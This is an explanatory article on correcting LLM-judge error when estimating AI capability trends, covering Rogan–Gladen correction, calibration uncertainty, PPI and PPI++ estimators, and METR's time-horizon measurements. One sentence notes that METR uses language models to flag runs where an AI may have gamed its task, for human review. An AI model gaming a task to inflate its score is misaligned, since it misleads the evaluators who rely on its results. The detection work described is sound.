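# How errors in calibrating LLM judges carry through to estimates of AI capability trends

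## From a judge's verdict to a capability trend

An AI capability trend describes how the measured performance of AI models changes with their release dates. Analysts give each model a set of tasks, score its outputs, plot the scores against release dates and fit a line or curve through the points. Claims about the pace of AI progress usually come from the slope of such a line, and many forecasts come from extending it past the newest model.

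A short program can score some tasks, such as code that must pass tests or a sum with one right answer. No such program exists for a legal summary or a lesson plan. Experts can grade those, but they are slow and expensive, and *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) names expert grading as a major cost of testing AI on professional work. Researchers therefore often give the grading to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and writes text. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a low-cost and scalable alternative to human evaluation. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) adds that LLMs do not get tired or misread the guidelines in the way human graders do, but also notes that the field has no standard procedure for deciding when a model can replace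 a person.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades the outputs of AI systems. It receives the task, the output and usually a rubric or an answer key, and returns a verdict, which may be a number on a scale or just "correct" or "incorrect". In some evaluations, the judge instead compares two outputs and picks the better one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, treats the correct-or-incorrect verdict on a single output as the easiest case to analyse and one of the most common.

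### What the judge is meant to reproduce

A judge's verdict stands in for the verdict a person would have given, which is called the reference label. Lee and colleagues treat human evaluation as the truth, and assume that human graders either agree or have a fixed rule for settling disagreements. Lyu and Thompson are more cautious. They take their reference labels from workers who report experience in the relevant occupation, and measure agreement with those workers, "not with an assumed objective truth". A judge's "error" is therefore always a departure from a chosen reference, and the same judge would have different error rates if different graders had supplied the labels.

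The kind of agreement one checks also matters. In an example from Lyu and Thompson, someone with paralegal experience scores five AI-drafted summaries of legal cases from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means acceptable. The scores are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. A judge gives the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both put the summaries in the same order, so a test based on rankings would show perfect agreement. But the paralegal accepts three of the five summaries and the judge accepts none. Many capability trends plot the share of outputs that pass, which requires a judge to get the level of the scores right as well as the order.

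### One hundred graded answers

Suppose people have labelled 100 answers from an AI model and an LLM judge has graded the same 100. The counts below are invented, but they give the judge the same error rates Lee and colleagues use in their simulations.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label "correct" | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Reference label "incorrect" | 12 | 28 | 40 |
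| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

These 100 answers are a calibration sample, a set of outputs that have both a judge verdict and a reference label. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) calls this a golden set. The table gives several quantities directly.

- **Sensitivity**, written q1, is the probability that the judge accepts an output whose reference label is "correct". Here it is 54/60, or 0.90.
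- **Specificity**, written q0, is the probability that the judge rejects an output whose reference label is "incorrect". Here it is 28/40, or 0.70. The remainder, 1 − q0 = 0.30, is the false-positive rate.
- **J**, also known as Youden's index, is q0 + q1 − 1, which gives 0.60. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that guesses has a J of 0, and so does one that accepts everything, since its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0.
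- **The raw score** is the share of outputs that the judge accepts, 66%.

The model scores 60% on the reference labels, so the raw score is six points too high. The judge rejected six good answers and accepted twelve bad ones, and these errors only partly cancel. A corrected score uses the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity to estimate, from the raw score, the share of answers that would be labeled good in the reference set. This correction is useful for the next 5,000 answers, which the judge will grade and no person will read. It isn't needed for these 100 because they already have reference labels.

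Plain agreement, which is 82 out of 100 here, is a poor way to report the judge's accuracy in a trend. It depends on the mix of good and bad answers, as Collot and colleagues stress, and in a trend that mix keeps changing. If a newer model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge accepts 81 of the 90 correct answers and 3 of the 10 incorrect ones. Its agreement with the labels rises to 88, although the judge is no better than before.

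From the older model to the newer one, the true score rose by 30 points, from 60 to 90, while the raw score rose by 18, from 66 to 84. The raw increase divided by the true increase is 0.60, which is J. Collot and colleagues show that the raw difference between any two models equals the true difference multiplied by J, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both.

### How well 100 labels pin down a judge

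A different set of 100 answers would have produced a somewhat different table. The standard error of an estimate measures how much it typically varies between samples. For a proportion p estimated from m cases, it is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/m. The specificity above comes from 40 answers, so its standard error is about 0.07. The standard error of the sensitivity is smaller, about 0.04, because the sensitivity comes from 60 answers and is closer to 1, where proportions vary less.

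The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. That gives 0.82 to 0.98 for sensitivity, 0.56 to 0.84 for specificity and 0.44 to 0.76 for J. Even with 100 human labels, the false-positive rate could plausibly be as low as 16% or as high as 44%.

Statisticians test a method for making intervals by its coverage, which is the proportion of intervals, over many repetitions, that contain the true value. A method for 95% intervals should have 95% coverage, and statisticians check this by simulating data for which they know the truth. If a method leaves out a source of error, its intervals tend to be too narrow and its coverage falls below the stated level.

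An interval based on an LLM judge's verdicts should include two sources of uncertainty. The first is sampling error, which arises because the judge grades only a sample of outputs. The second is calibration uncertainty, which arises because the judge's error rates are estimated on a finite sample. Grading is cheap, so analysts can reduce sampling error nearly to zero by having the judge grade more outputs. Lee and colleagues point out that the width of the interval then depends only on the size of the calibration sample. In the table, the judge's specificity is estimated from 40 incorrect answers, and another 10,000 machine verdicts would not make that estimate more precise.

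Here, "calibration" means checking a judge against reference labels to estimate its error rates. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, instead call a judge calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) use conformal prediction, which puts an interval around a single rating. In that work, "coverage" is the chance that the interval contains the human rating for that output. Both approaches concern individual verdicts, whereas a trend depends on the error in averages over hundreds or thousands of them.

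### From scores to a trend

Put together, the route from a judge to a forecast is a chain of estimates:

1. People label a calibration sample, and the judge grades the same outputs.
2. Analysts estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from that sample.
3. The judge grades a larger set of outputs from each AI model, and the analysts convert each raw score into a corrected one.
4. They fit a trend through the corrected scores, ordered by release date.
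5. They extend the trend beyond the newest model.

Each step takes the previous step's result as its input, including any error in it. Fiedler notes that researchers commonly report raw scores with neither a correction nor a confidence interval. Skipping these early steps leaves the judge's mistakes in the scores, unmeasured.

Because labels cost money, evaluators may estimate the judge's error rates once and apply them to every model in a trend. This shared calibration assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on a model from 2023 as on one from 2026. Judge drift is a change in those rates from one graded model, or one date, to the next. Even without drift, an error in the shared specificity estimate carries into every score, so fitting a line through thirty scores does not average it out the way it tends to average out random noise in each one.

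The best-known capability trend, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is measured in time horizons rather than percentage scores. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines METR's 50% time horizon as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI model then attempts each task several times. METR fits an S-shaped curve of the model's success rate against the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the AI spends on them.

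Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the natural summary of the trend is the doubling time of the fitted curve. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new test infrastructure in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 21 and the faster rate by about 48. LLM judges had no part in that revision, but it shows how a moderate change in a slope becomes a large change in a forecast.

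METR mostly avoids the need for a judge by choosing tasks with success criteria that software can check. Language models later help flag runs in which the AI may have gamed the task, and human reviewers then examine those runs. Much of the wider evidence also comes from tasks that software can check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for signs of acceleration and found it on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Finding out would require grading those tasks, which at any scale probably means using LLM judges. Measurement is becoming more difficult for METR too. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities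 "are getting harder to measure".

The error bars on published trends depend on what the analysts chose to vary. METR's intervals for time horizons come from a bootstrap, a method that redraws the data at random many times and refits the curve each time. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that it redraws families of related tasks, single tasks and single attempts. The human completion times stay fixed, although METR describes them as quite noisy. In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and the doubling time.

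An analyst can do the same for a judge by varying sensitivity and specificity over the range that the calibration sample allows, and recomputing every score, the slope and the forecast each time. This shows how much of a reported trend, and of its error bar, depends on the calibration step. For the judge in the table, the calibration sample allows a false-positive rate anywhere from 16% to 44%, so an analyst who treats the estimate of 30% as exact will publish an error bar that omits this uncertainty.

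## Correcting one score and its interval

Let θ (theta) stand for the true share correct: the share of a model's outputs that the reference labels would accept. The judge can accept an output in two ways. The output may be correct, with probability θ, and then the judge accepts it with probability q1. Or it may be incorrect, with probability 1 − θ, and then the judge accepts it by mistake with probability 1 − q0. Adding the two gives the expected raw score:

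expected raw score = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)·(1 − q0) = (1 − q0) + J·θ

This is a straight line in θ with slope J. It runs from the false-positive rate, for a model that gets nothing right, to q1, for a model that gets everything right. For a judge with specificity 0.80 and sensitivity 0.90, J is 0.70 and the expected raw score lies between 20% and 90%.

| True share correct | Expected raw score | Error in points |
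|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | +20 |
| 30% | 41% | +11 |
| 57.1% | 60% | +2.9 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 |
| 90% | 83% | −7 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

A weak model produces many incorrect outputs, and the judge wrongly accepts enough of them to make the raw score too high. With a strong model, most of the judge's mistakes are correct outputs it rejects, so the raw score is too low. The two kinds of mistake cancel when θ equals (1 − q0) / [(1 − q0) + (1 − q1)], which is two thirds for this judge and 75% for the judge that Lee and colleagues simulate, whose specificity is 0.70. If a series of models improves past this value of θ, the raw scores are too high at the start and too low at the end.

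### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

corrected score = (raw score + q0 − 1) / J

The numerator subtracts the false-positive rate, and dividing by J restores the compressed scale to its full length. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) for epidemiologists, who had been using the share of positive tests to estimate how common a disease is. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges, with "correct" in place of "ill".

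Suppose a judge grades 2,000 outputs from one model and accepts 1,200 of them, a raw score of 0.60. People separately labelled 200 outputs, 100 as correct and 100 as incorrect. The judge accepted 90 of the correct ones and rejected 80 of the incorrect ones, so the estimates are q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.80. The corrected score is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.571.

The formula can also give impossible scores. If this judge accepted only 15% of a model's outputs, the corrected score would be −7%, because the judge is expected to accept 20% even when every output is wrong. A raw score above the estimated sensitivity gives a corrected score over 100%. Analysts usually set such values to 0% or 100%. In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) had to do this in 4% of about a million simulated data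 sets. They suggest that an impossible value can mean the error rates don't fit the data at hand, in which case it may be better to find out why before correcting.

Too few labels can also push a corrected rate below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an LLM judge to check whether items recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. For Amazon's catalogue, the correction gave usable figures.

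The method extends to judges that grade on a scale. With k possible grades, the analyst replaces q0 and q1 with a k-by-k table of how often the judge gives each grade to outputs of each true grade, then inverts the table. Lee and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated papers graded from "strong reject" to "strong accept" by a judge that drifted towards the middle grades. The true number of "weak accepts" was 250. The judge's raw count averaged 312 and the corrected count averaged 265, but the corrected count varied much more between repetitions. With six grades, the analyst has to estimate thirty error rates instead of two, and has few labels for the rare grades.

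### Where the uncertainty comes from

The corrected score depends on three estimates: the raw score, the specificity and the sensitivity. The delta method combines their standard errors into a standard error for the corrected score. It multiplies each estimate's standard error by the rate at which the corrected score changes with that estimate, then takes the square root of the sum of the squares.

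A small rise in the raw score moves the corrected score by 1/J times as much. For a small rise in q0 the factor is (1 − θ)/J, and for a small rise in q1 it is −θ/J. Write p for the raw score, n for the number of graded outputs, and m0 and m1 for the numbers of calibration outputs with the labels "incorrect" and "correct". If the graded outputs and the calibration sample are independent, the variance is approximately:

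[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J²

The first term is the sampling error and the other two are calibration uncertainty. In the example they work out as follows.

| Input | Its standard error (points) | Effect of one point on the corrected score | Contribution (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.10 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 17% |
| Specificity | 4.00 | 0.61 | 2.45 | 41.5% |
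| Sensitivity | 3.00 | 0.82 | 2.45 | 41.5% |

The combined standard error is 3.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±7.5 points, from 49.7% to 64.6%. About 83% of the variance comes from calibration, so an analyst who treated the judge's error rates as exact would keep only the first term and report ±3.1 points.

Grading 20,000 outputs would narrow the interval only to ±6.9 points, and grading an unlimited number would narrow it only to ±6.8. Doubling the calibration sample to 200 labels of each type, with the original 2,000 graded outputs, would narrow it to ±5.7.

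Because J² is in the denominator, weaker judges produce wider intervals. With the same sample sizes and true score, lowering the judge's specificity to 0.60 and its sensitivity to 0.70 reduces J to 0.30 and widens the interval to ±23 points.

In this formula, specificity matters most at the weak end of a trend, where the factor (1 − θ)² gives it nearly all the weight, and sensitivity matters most at the strong end, where θ² does the same. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the weak end. Of 225 pregnant women in an East African survey who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had correctly identified 208 of 221 infected women and 31 of 32 uninfected ones. The corrected estimate of prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

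About four fifths of that variance comes from the 32 uninfected women. The corrected estimate would have been 5.7% if all 32 had tested negative, and −1% if only 30 had. When early models score close to zero on a benchmark, their corrected scores likewise depend heavily on how many incorrect outputs people have labelled.

Edwards and colleagues note that Rogan and Gladen's paper already gave the variance for both known and estimated error rates.

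### The adjusted interval

The plain formula fails when a calibration sample is small and the judge does well on it. If the judge correctly rejects 20 incorrect outputs out of 20, the estimated specificity is 1 and its estimated variance is 0. The formula then includes no uncertainty about the specificity, even though the estimate is based on only 20 labels.

Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published a repair in 2014, and Lee and colleagues adopt it. For a 95% interval it has four steps:

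1. Add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each half of the calibration sample, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 21 out of 22, or 0.955.
2. Add about 1.92 imaginary acceptances and the same number of rejections to the judge's verdicts on the graded outputs.
3. Recompute the corrected score and its variance from these adjusted figures.
4. Shift the centre of the interval slightly, to allow for the way the corrected score depends on the estimated error rates, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

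In the worked example, the adjusted interval runs from 49.6% to 65.0%, barely wider than the plain one. The imaginary observations have little effect because there are 100 labels of each type and the error rates are well away from zero.

To test this interval, Flor and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations of true prevalence, sensitivity, specificity and sample size, and simulated 1,000 data sets for each. Sensitivity and specificity lay between 0.6 and 1, and the validation samples had between 50 and 5,000 cases. The Lang–Reiczigel interval and a Bayesian interval both had coverage close to 95%, with a slight tendency to be too wide, though the Bayesian interval was very slightly shorter. Four older methods had coverage well below 95%.

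Three of those four treat the judge's error rates as known, which explains their failure. The fourth is Rogan and Gladen's interval, and Flor and colleagues attribute its failure to its normal approximation. But they also found that this interval was much shorter than the Lang–Reiczigel interval. In the worked example, the half-widths of the plain and adjusted intervals differ by only about 0.2 points, so the approximation may not be the whole explanation.

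### Redrawing the data instead

A bootstrap gives an interval without a variance formula. Fiedler resamples the calibration items and the graded items separately, recomputes the corrected score each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The same code works for the difference between two models' scores or for a percentage change, each of which would otherwise need its own formula.

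Resampling can also handle outputs that come in groups. The term p(1 − p)/n assumes that each graded output is an independent draw, so it will be too small if a benchmark has ten questions about each of a hundred documents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used a judge to decide whether pairs of points from different reviews were similar. Its 65,704 pairs were grouped by paper, with 82 papers in all. The judge had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94 on the calibration sample. In each of 10,000 rounds, the study resampled whole papers, drew a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions based on the calibration counts, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to the result.

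This recipe applies directly to benchmark scores, with families of tasks in place of papers. But if the judge got 20 out of 20 right, every redraw also gives 20 out of 20, and the uncertainty in that error rate disappears again. The adjusted interval avoids this problem.

Bayesian methods avoid the problem by describing each error rate with a Beta distribution, which still has some width when the judge makes no errors in the calibration sample. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used this approach to estimate the difference between two experimental conditions, correcting each one separately and drawing 200,000 values. The 95% interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, too wide to tell which condition scored higher. According to the paper, a larger calibration sample would narrow the interval but would not show whether error rates measured on the 288 audited rows apply to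 the 300 target cases.

### How the corrected interval performed in tests

Lee and colleagues first checked the method on simulated data. They fixed the judge at q0 = 0.70 and q1 = 0.90 and varied the true score θ from 0 to 1 in 21 steps. At each step they generated 10,000 pairs of data sets. Each pair had 1,000 graded outputs and 200 calibration labels, split equally between correct and incorrect outputs. Intervals built from the raw score almost never contained the true score, except at the few values of θ near the crossing point. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every value of θ. The result held for three other combinations of error rates and for 500 labels.

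These simulations satisfy every assumption behind the method, so they mainly confirm the algebra. The harder test used Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous AI responses to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The score is a model's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins, and the reference labels are people's votes. Lee and colleagues used six models, with win rates from 21% (LLaMA-13B) to 85% (GPT-4), and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They calibrated on 10% of the labelled comparisons, tested on the other 90%, and repeated this over 100 random splits.

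The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and coverage ranged from 95% to 99%. With only 100 splits, 97% coverage is hard to tell apart from 95%, but there is no sign that the intervals were too narrow. They were wide, with average lengths from 0.178 to 0.267, or roughly ±9 to ±13 points. A model could improve considerably between releases and its score could still fall within an interval of that size.

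### Which outputs to label

Analysts can sometimes choose how many correct and incorrect outputs go into the calibration sample. Lee and colleagues show that when q0 and q1 are both close to 1, the shortest interval comes from a ratio of roughly:

m0/m1 = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)]

Their adaptive procedure starts with a pilot, for example ten labels of each type. It estimates the judge's error rates from the pilot, puts these and the raw score into the formula, and allocates the remaining labels accordingly.

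In the worked example, the formula gives 97 incorrect outputs and 103 correct ones, so an equal split is already about right. Using the formula helps more when a model's accuracy is very low or very high. With q0 = 0.70, q1 = 0.90 and 200 labels, it gives 151 incorrect outputs and 49 correct ones for a model that is right 10% of the time, and 50 incorrect and 150 correct for a model that is right 90% of the time. In both cases, the interval is about a sixth shorter than with an equal split, if the judge grades very many outputs. The best allocation changes with accuracy, so no single allocation suits both the oldest and the newest models in a trend.

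The budget leaves out some of the labelling, because nobody knows whether an output is correct until someone has labelled it. If 57% of outputs are correct, people must label about 233 random outputs to find 100 incorrect ones. Selecting outputs that the judge rejected would find incorrect ones faster, but it would distort the estimates because the sample would contain too few of the incorrect outputs that the judge accepts.

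### When direct human scoring is better

People could also use the same 200 labels to score the model directly, without a judge, by labeling 200 random outputs and reporting the share that is correct. For a true score of 57.1%, the interval would be ±6.9 points. This is narrower than the ±7.5 points from the corrected judge, even though the corrected estimate also uses 2,000 machine verdicts.

Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth having. They assume a large random calibration sample and unlimited machine grading, so that only calibration uncertainty remains. The corrected judge then has the smaller variance if:

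J²·θ(1 − θ) ≥ (1 − θ)·q0(1 − q0) + θ·q1(1 − q1)

The left side is the variance in the judge's verdicts that comes from real differences between correct and incorrect outputs, and the right side is the variance that comes from the judge's mistakes. The two sides add up to the total variance of the verdicts, so the condition requires at least half of that total to reflect the labels. Equivalently, the correlation between verdicts and labels must be at least 0.71. The worked example just meets the condition, with both sides equal to 0.12.

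If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected judge cannot do better than direct scoring at any true score unless both exceed about 0.854. At 0.90 it does better for true scores between 17% and 83%, and at 0.95 for those between 6% and 94%. Outside those ranges, as with the newest models on a nearly solved benchmark, direct scoring is better because a share close to 0 or 1 is easy to estimate from a random sample.

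Lee and colleagues placed seven judges on this map using Chatbot Arena comparisons. None met the condition, though the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition when used to estimate GPT-4's win rate. Chatbot Arena is a demanding test because its reference labels are the votes of individual users, whose tastes differ. Judges may do better on tasks with clearer standards.

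Another option is prediction-powered inference, the subject of the next section, which combines machine verdicts with direct human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares it with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. An analyst can also calibrate the judge's continuous scores instead of reducing them to accept or reject. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), this produced intervals nine times narrower than those from the Rogan–Gladen correction.

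### When correction makes the estimate worse

Correction removes a bias but adds variance, so it does not always improve the estimate. In *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator in prevalence studies*, Fiedler cites Greiner (2003) for the result that a corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the raw one. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, equals the squared bias plus the variance.

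In the worked example, if the true score is 57.1%, the raw score is closer to the truth on average than the corrected score. The raw score is 2.9 points too high and has a standard error of 1.1 points, so its typical error (the root mean squared error) is 3.1 points. The corrected score has almost no bias but a standard error of 3.8 points, so its typical error is about 3.8 points.

The objection applies when the raw score's bias is smaller than the noise that correction adds. This happens near the crossing point, where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel. For this judge, with 100 labels of each type and 2,000 graded outputs, the raw score has the smaller error when the true score is between about 54% and 79%. With 1,000 labels of each type, that range shrinks to 62–72%. Outside the range, the raw score has the larger error, and grading more outputs can't remove its bias.

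A low J also inflates the variance, which makes the objection relevant. *Comparing Correction Methods to Reduce Misclassification Bias* (Kloos, Meertens and colleagues, 2021) derives the errors of several estimators for use in official statistics, where an algorithm might count solar panels in satellite images. The table gives typical errors, in points, for the paper's two examples, each with 1,000 labels.

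| | True share 50%, q0 = 0.60, q1 = 0.70 | True share 98%, q0 = 0.94, q1 = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 5.00 | 2.82 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 5.00 | 0.60 |
| Direct labels only | 1.58 | 0.44 |

Correction with a thousand labels does not improve the estimate from the poor classifier. It cuts the error of the estimate from the good one by almost four fifths, though direct labelling is still better. Kloos and colleagues favour another estimator, based on the probability that an item is correct given the classifier's verdict. It has a lower error than Rogan–Gladen when the calibration sample has the same share of correct items as the population. That condition fails when the same sample is used for models of different ability.

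Correction also had a noticeable downside on Chatbot Arena. Lee and colleagues counted how often each method ranked all six models in the same order as the human votes.

| Judge | Calibration share | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well, and correcting its scores with a small calibration sample mostly added noise. With four times as many calibration labels, the corrected scores did better than the raw ones.

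The raw score's error bar can be unreliable even when the raw score has the smaller mean squared error. In the worked example, an analyst who skipped the correction would report 60% ± 2.1 points. If the true score is 57.1%, intervals built that way contain it only about a quarter of the time. Leaving scores uncorrected is also harder to justify for a trend than for a single model, because raw scores shrink the gain between any two models to J times its true size.

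## Combining judge scores with a labelled subset

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. But if people label a random sample of the outputs being scored, the share they accept is itself an estimate of the model's score, which prediction-powered inference (PPI) also uses. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for data sets in which people have measured a few values and a machine-learning system has predicted the rest. PPI needs no assumptions about how the system makes its predictions, so it also works for an LLM judge.

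### The estimator and its variance

Count each verdict and each label as 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". The judge's error on an output is its verdict minus the label: +1 for a bad answer it accepts, −1 for a good answer it rejects, and 0 otherwise. Suppose n outputs have only a verdict, and m others, chosen at random, have both a verdict and a label. Then:

PPI estimate = mean verdict on the n outputs − mean judge error on the m labelled outputs

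For example, people label 200 random outputs from a model and accept 120. The judge accepts 108 of those 120 and 16 of the other 80, so its estimated sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 and 0.80, as in the previous section's worked example. With 16 wrong acceptances and 12 wrong rejections, its mean error is (16 − 12)/200, or +2 points. The judge accepts 1,200 of 2,000 further outputs, a raw score of 60%, so the PPI estimate is 60 − 2 = 58%. The labels alone give 60%, and Rogan–Gladen gives 57.1%.

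The estimate is unbiased however the judge goes wrong, because its average error on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of its average error on the rest. Its variance has two parts:

p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − θ)(1 − q0) + θ(1 − q1) − (p − θ)²]/m

The term in brackets is the variance of the judge's error, which equals the share of outputs the judge gets wrong minus the square of its average error. Dividing it by m gives the calibration uncertainty. If the true score is 57.1%, calibration accounts for 86% of the total variance, and the 95% interval is ±5.6 points. Grading an unlimited number of outputs with the judge would narrow the interval only to ±5.2 points.

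### The tuned weight

With a poor judge, plain PPI can do worse than the labels alone, because the judge's errors vary more than the labels do. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight, λ (lambda):

PPI++ estimate = mean label + λ × (mean verdict on the n outputs − mean verdict on the m labelled outputs)

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so an analyst can choose the value that minimises the variance:

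λ = n/(n + m) × (covariance of verdict and label)/(variance of verdict)

In the example, this comes to 0.65. The judge accepted 62% of the labelled outputs and 60% of the others, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly better than average. PPI++ therefore lowers the human score of 60% by 0.65 × 2 points, to 58.7%.

The next table compares the half-widths of 95% intervals, in points, for a true score of 57.1%, 200 random labels and 2,000 further verdicts.

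| Method | q0 = 0.80, q1 = 0.90 | q0 = 0.60, q1 = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.5 | 23.0 |
| PPI | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| PPI++ | 5.1 | 6.6 |

With the weaker judge, λ falls to 0.27 and PPI++ gives almost the same interval as the labels alone. The PPI++ variance still includes calibration uncertainty, which is the variance of (label − λ × verdict) divided by m.

In practice the analyst must estimate λ from the same labels. Liu, Zou and colleagues warn in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) that this can add substantial variability when there are few labels. This is why some later methods shrink or regularise λ.

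### The influence-function estimator

An influence function describes how much each observation moves an estimate. The efficient influence function (EIF) belongs to the estimator with the smallest variance that is achievable in large samples. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives it for LLM judges and turns it into a procedure:

1. Among the labelled outputs, find the share that is correct for each verdict. In the example, 108 of the 124 accepted outputs are correct (87.1%), and so are 12 of the 76 rejected ones (15.8%).
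2. Give every output, labelled or not, the share that goes with its verdict, and take the average.
3. Add the mean difference between the labels and these shares on the labelled outputs. With accept-or-reject verdicts this is zero, because the shares came from the same outputs.

The judge accepted 1,324 of the 2,200 outputs, so the estimate is 58.7%, the same as with PPI++. The paper proves that for binary verdicts the two methods and maximum likelihood are equivalent in large samples. Plain PPI has a larger variance, and Rogan–Gladen's is larger still unless the judge is perfect. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a constrained form of maximum likelihood, which builds the judge's error rates into the estimate instead of correcting the score afterwards.

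The difference in precision between Rogan–Gladen and PPI++ depends on ρ, the correlation between verdicts and labels. With unlimited machine grading and the same random labels, Rogan–Gladen's variance is the PPI++ variance divided by ρ². A correlation of 0.5 therefore makes the Rogan–Gladen interval twice as wide as the PPI++ interval.

The paper tested the methods on simulated sets of 2,000 outputs, of which 1%, 5% or 10% had labels. It varied the true score from 10% to 90% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 0.6 to 0.8, with 1,000 repetitions for each combination. All the corrected methods had coverage close to the nominal 90%, although Rogan–Gladen's intervals tended to be too wide when there were few labels. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, intervals from PPI++ and the EIF estimator were typically 35–55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When both were 0.6,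 Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and the EIF estimator.

The test on real data used Chatbot Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and a random 10% of the votes served as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the coverage of raw scores ranged from nearly 100%, where the judge's mistakes happened to cancel, to 0%. The corrected methods all held up, but their 90% intervals differed greatly in width:

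| Method | Mean width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++, EIF, maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

An interval 0.76 wide covers most of the possible win rates, so it is useless for measuring a trend. The comparison doesn't include an estimate from the human labels alone. For 41 to 49 human votes, the usual formula gives that estimate an interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges, whose J was only between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added little or nothing on these data.

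When the judge gives ratings instead of verdicts, a single weight λ may no longer be the best choice. In a further simulation with a three-point rating and a continuous true quality, estimating the average label separately for each rating gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when the relation between rating and quality was not linear.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

*Causal Judge Evaluation* applies a similar approach to judges that score on a continuous scale. It converts a judge's score into the expected reference label using isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing step function closest to the labels. Wherever a higher judge score goes with a lower average label, the method pools the neighbouring outputs and assigns them all their average label. A more flexible version also accounts for response length, because judges often favour long answers.

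The main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five AI configurations: Llama 3.3 70B, a second run of the same model, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided the reference labels. The share of outputs with reference labels ranged from 5% to 100%, and each setting was run 50 times.

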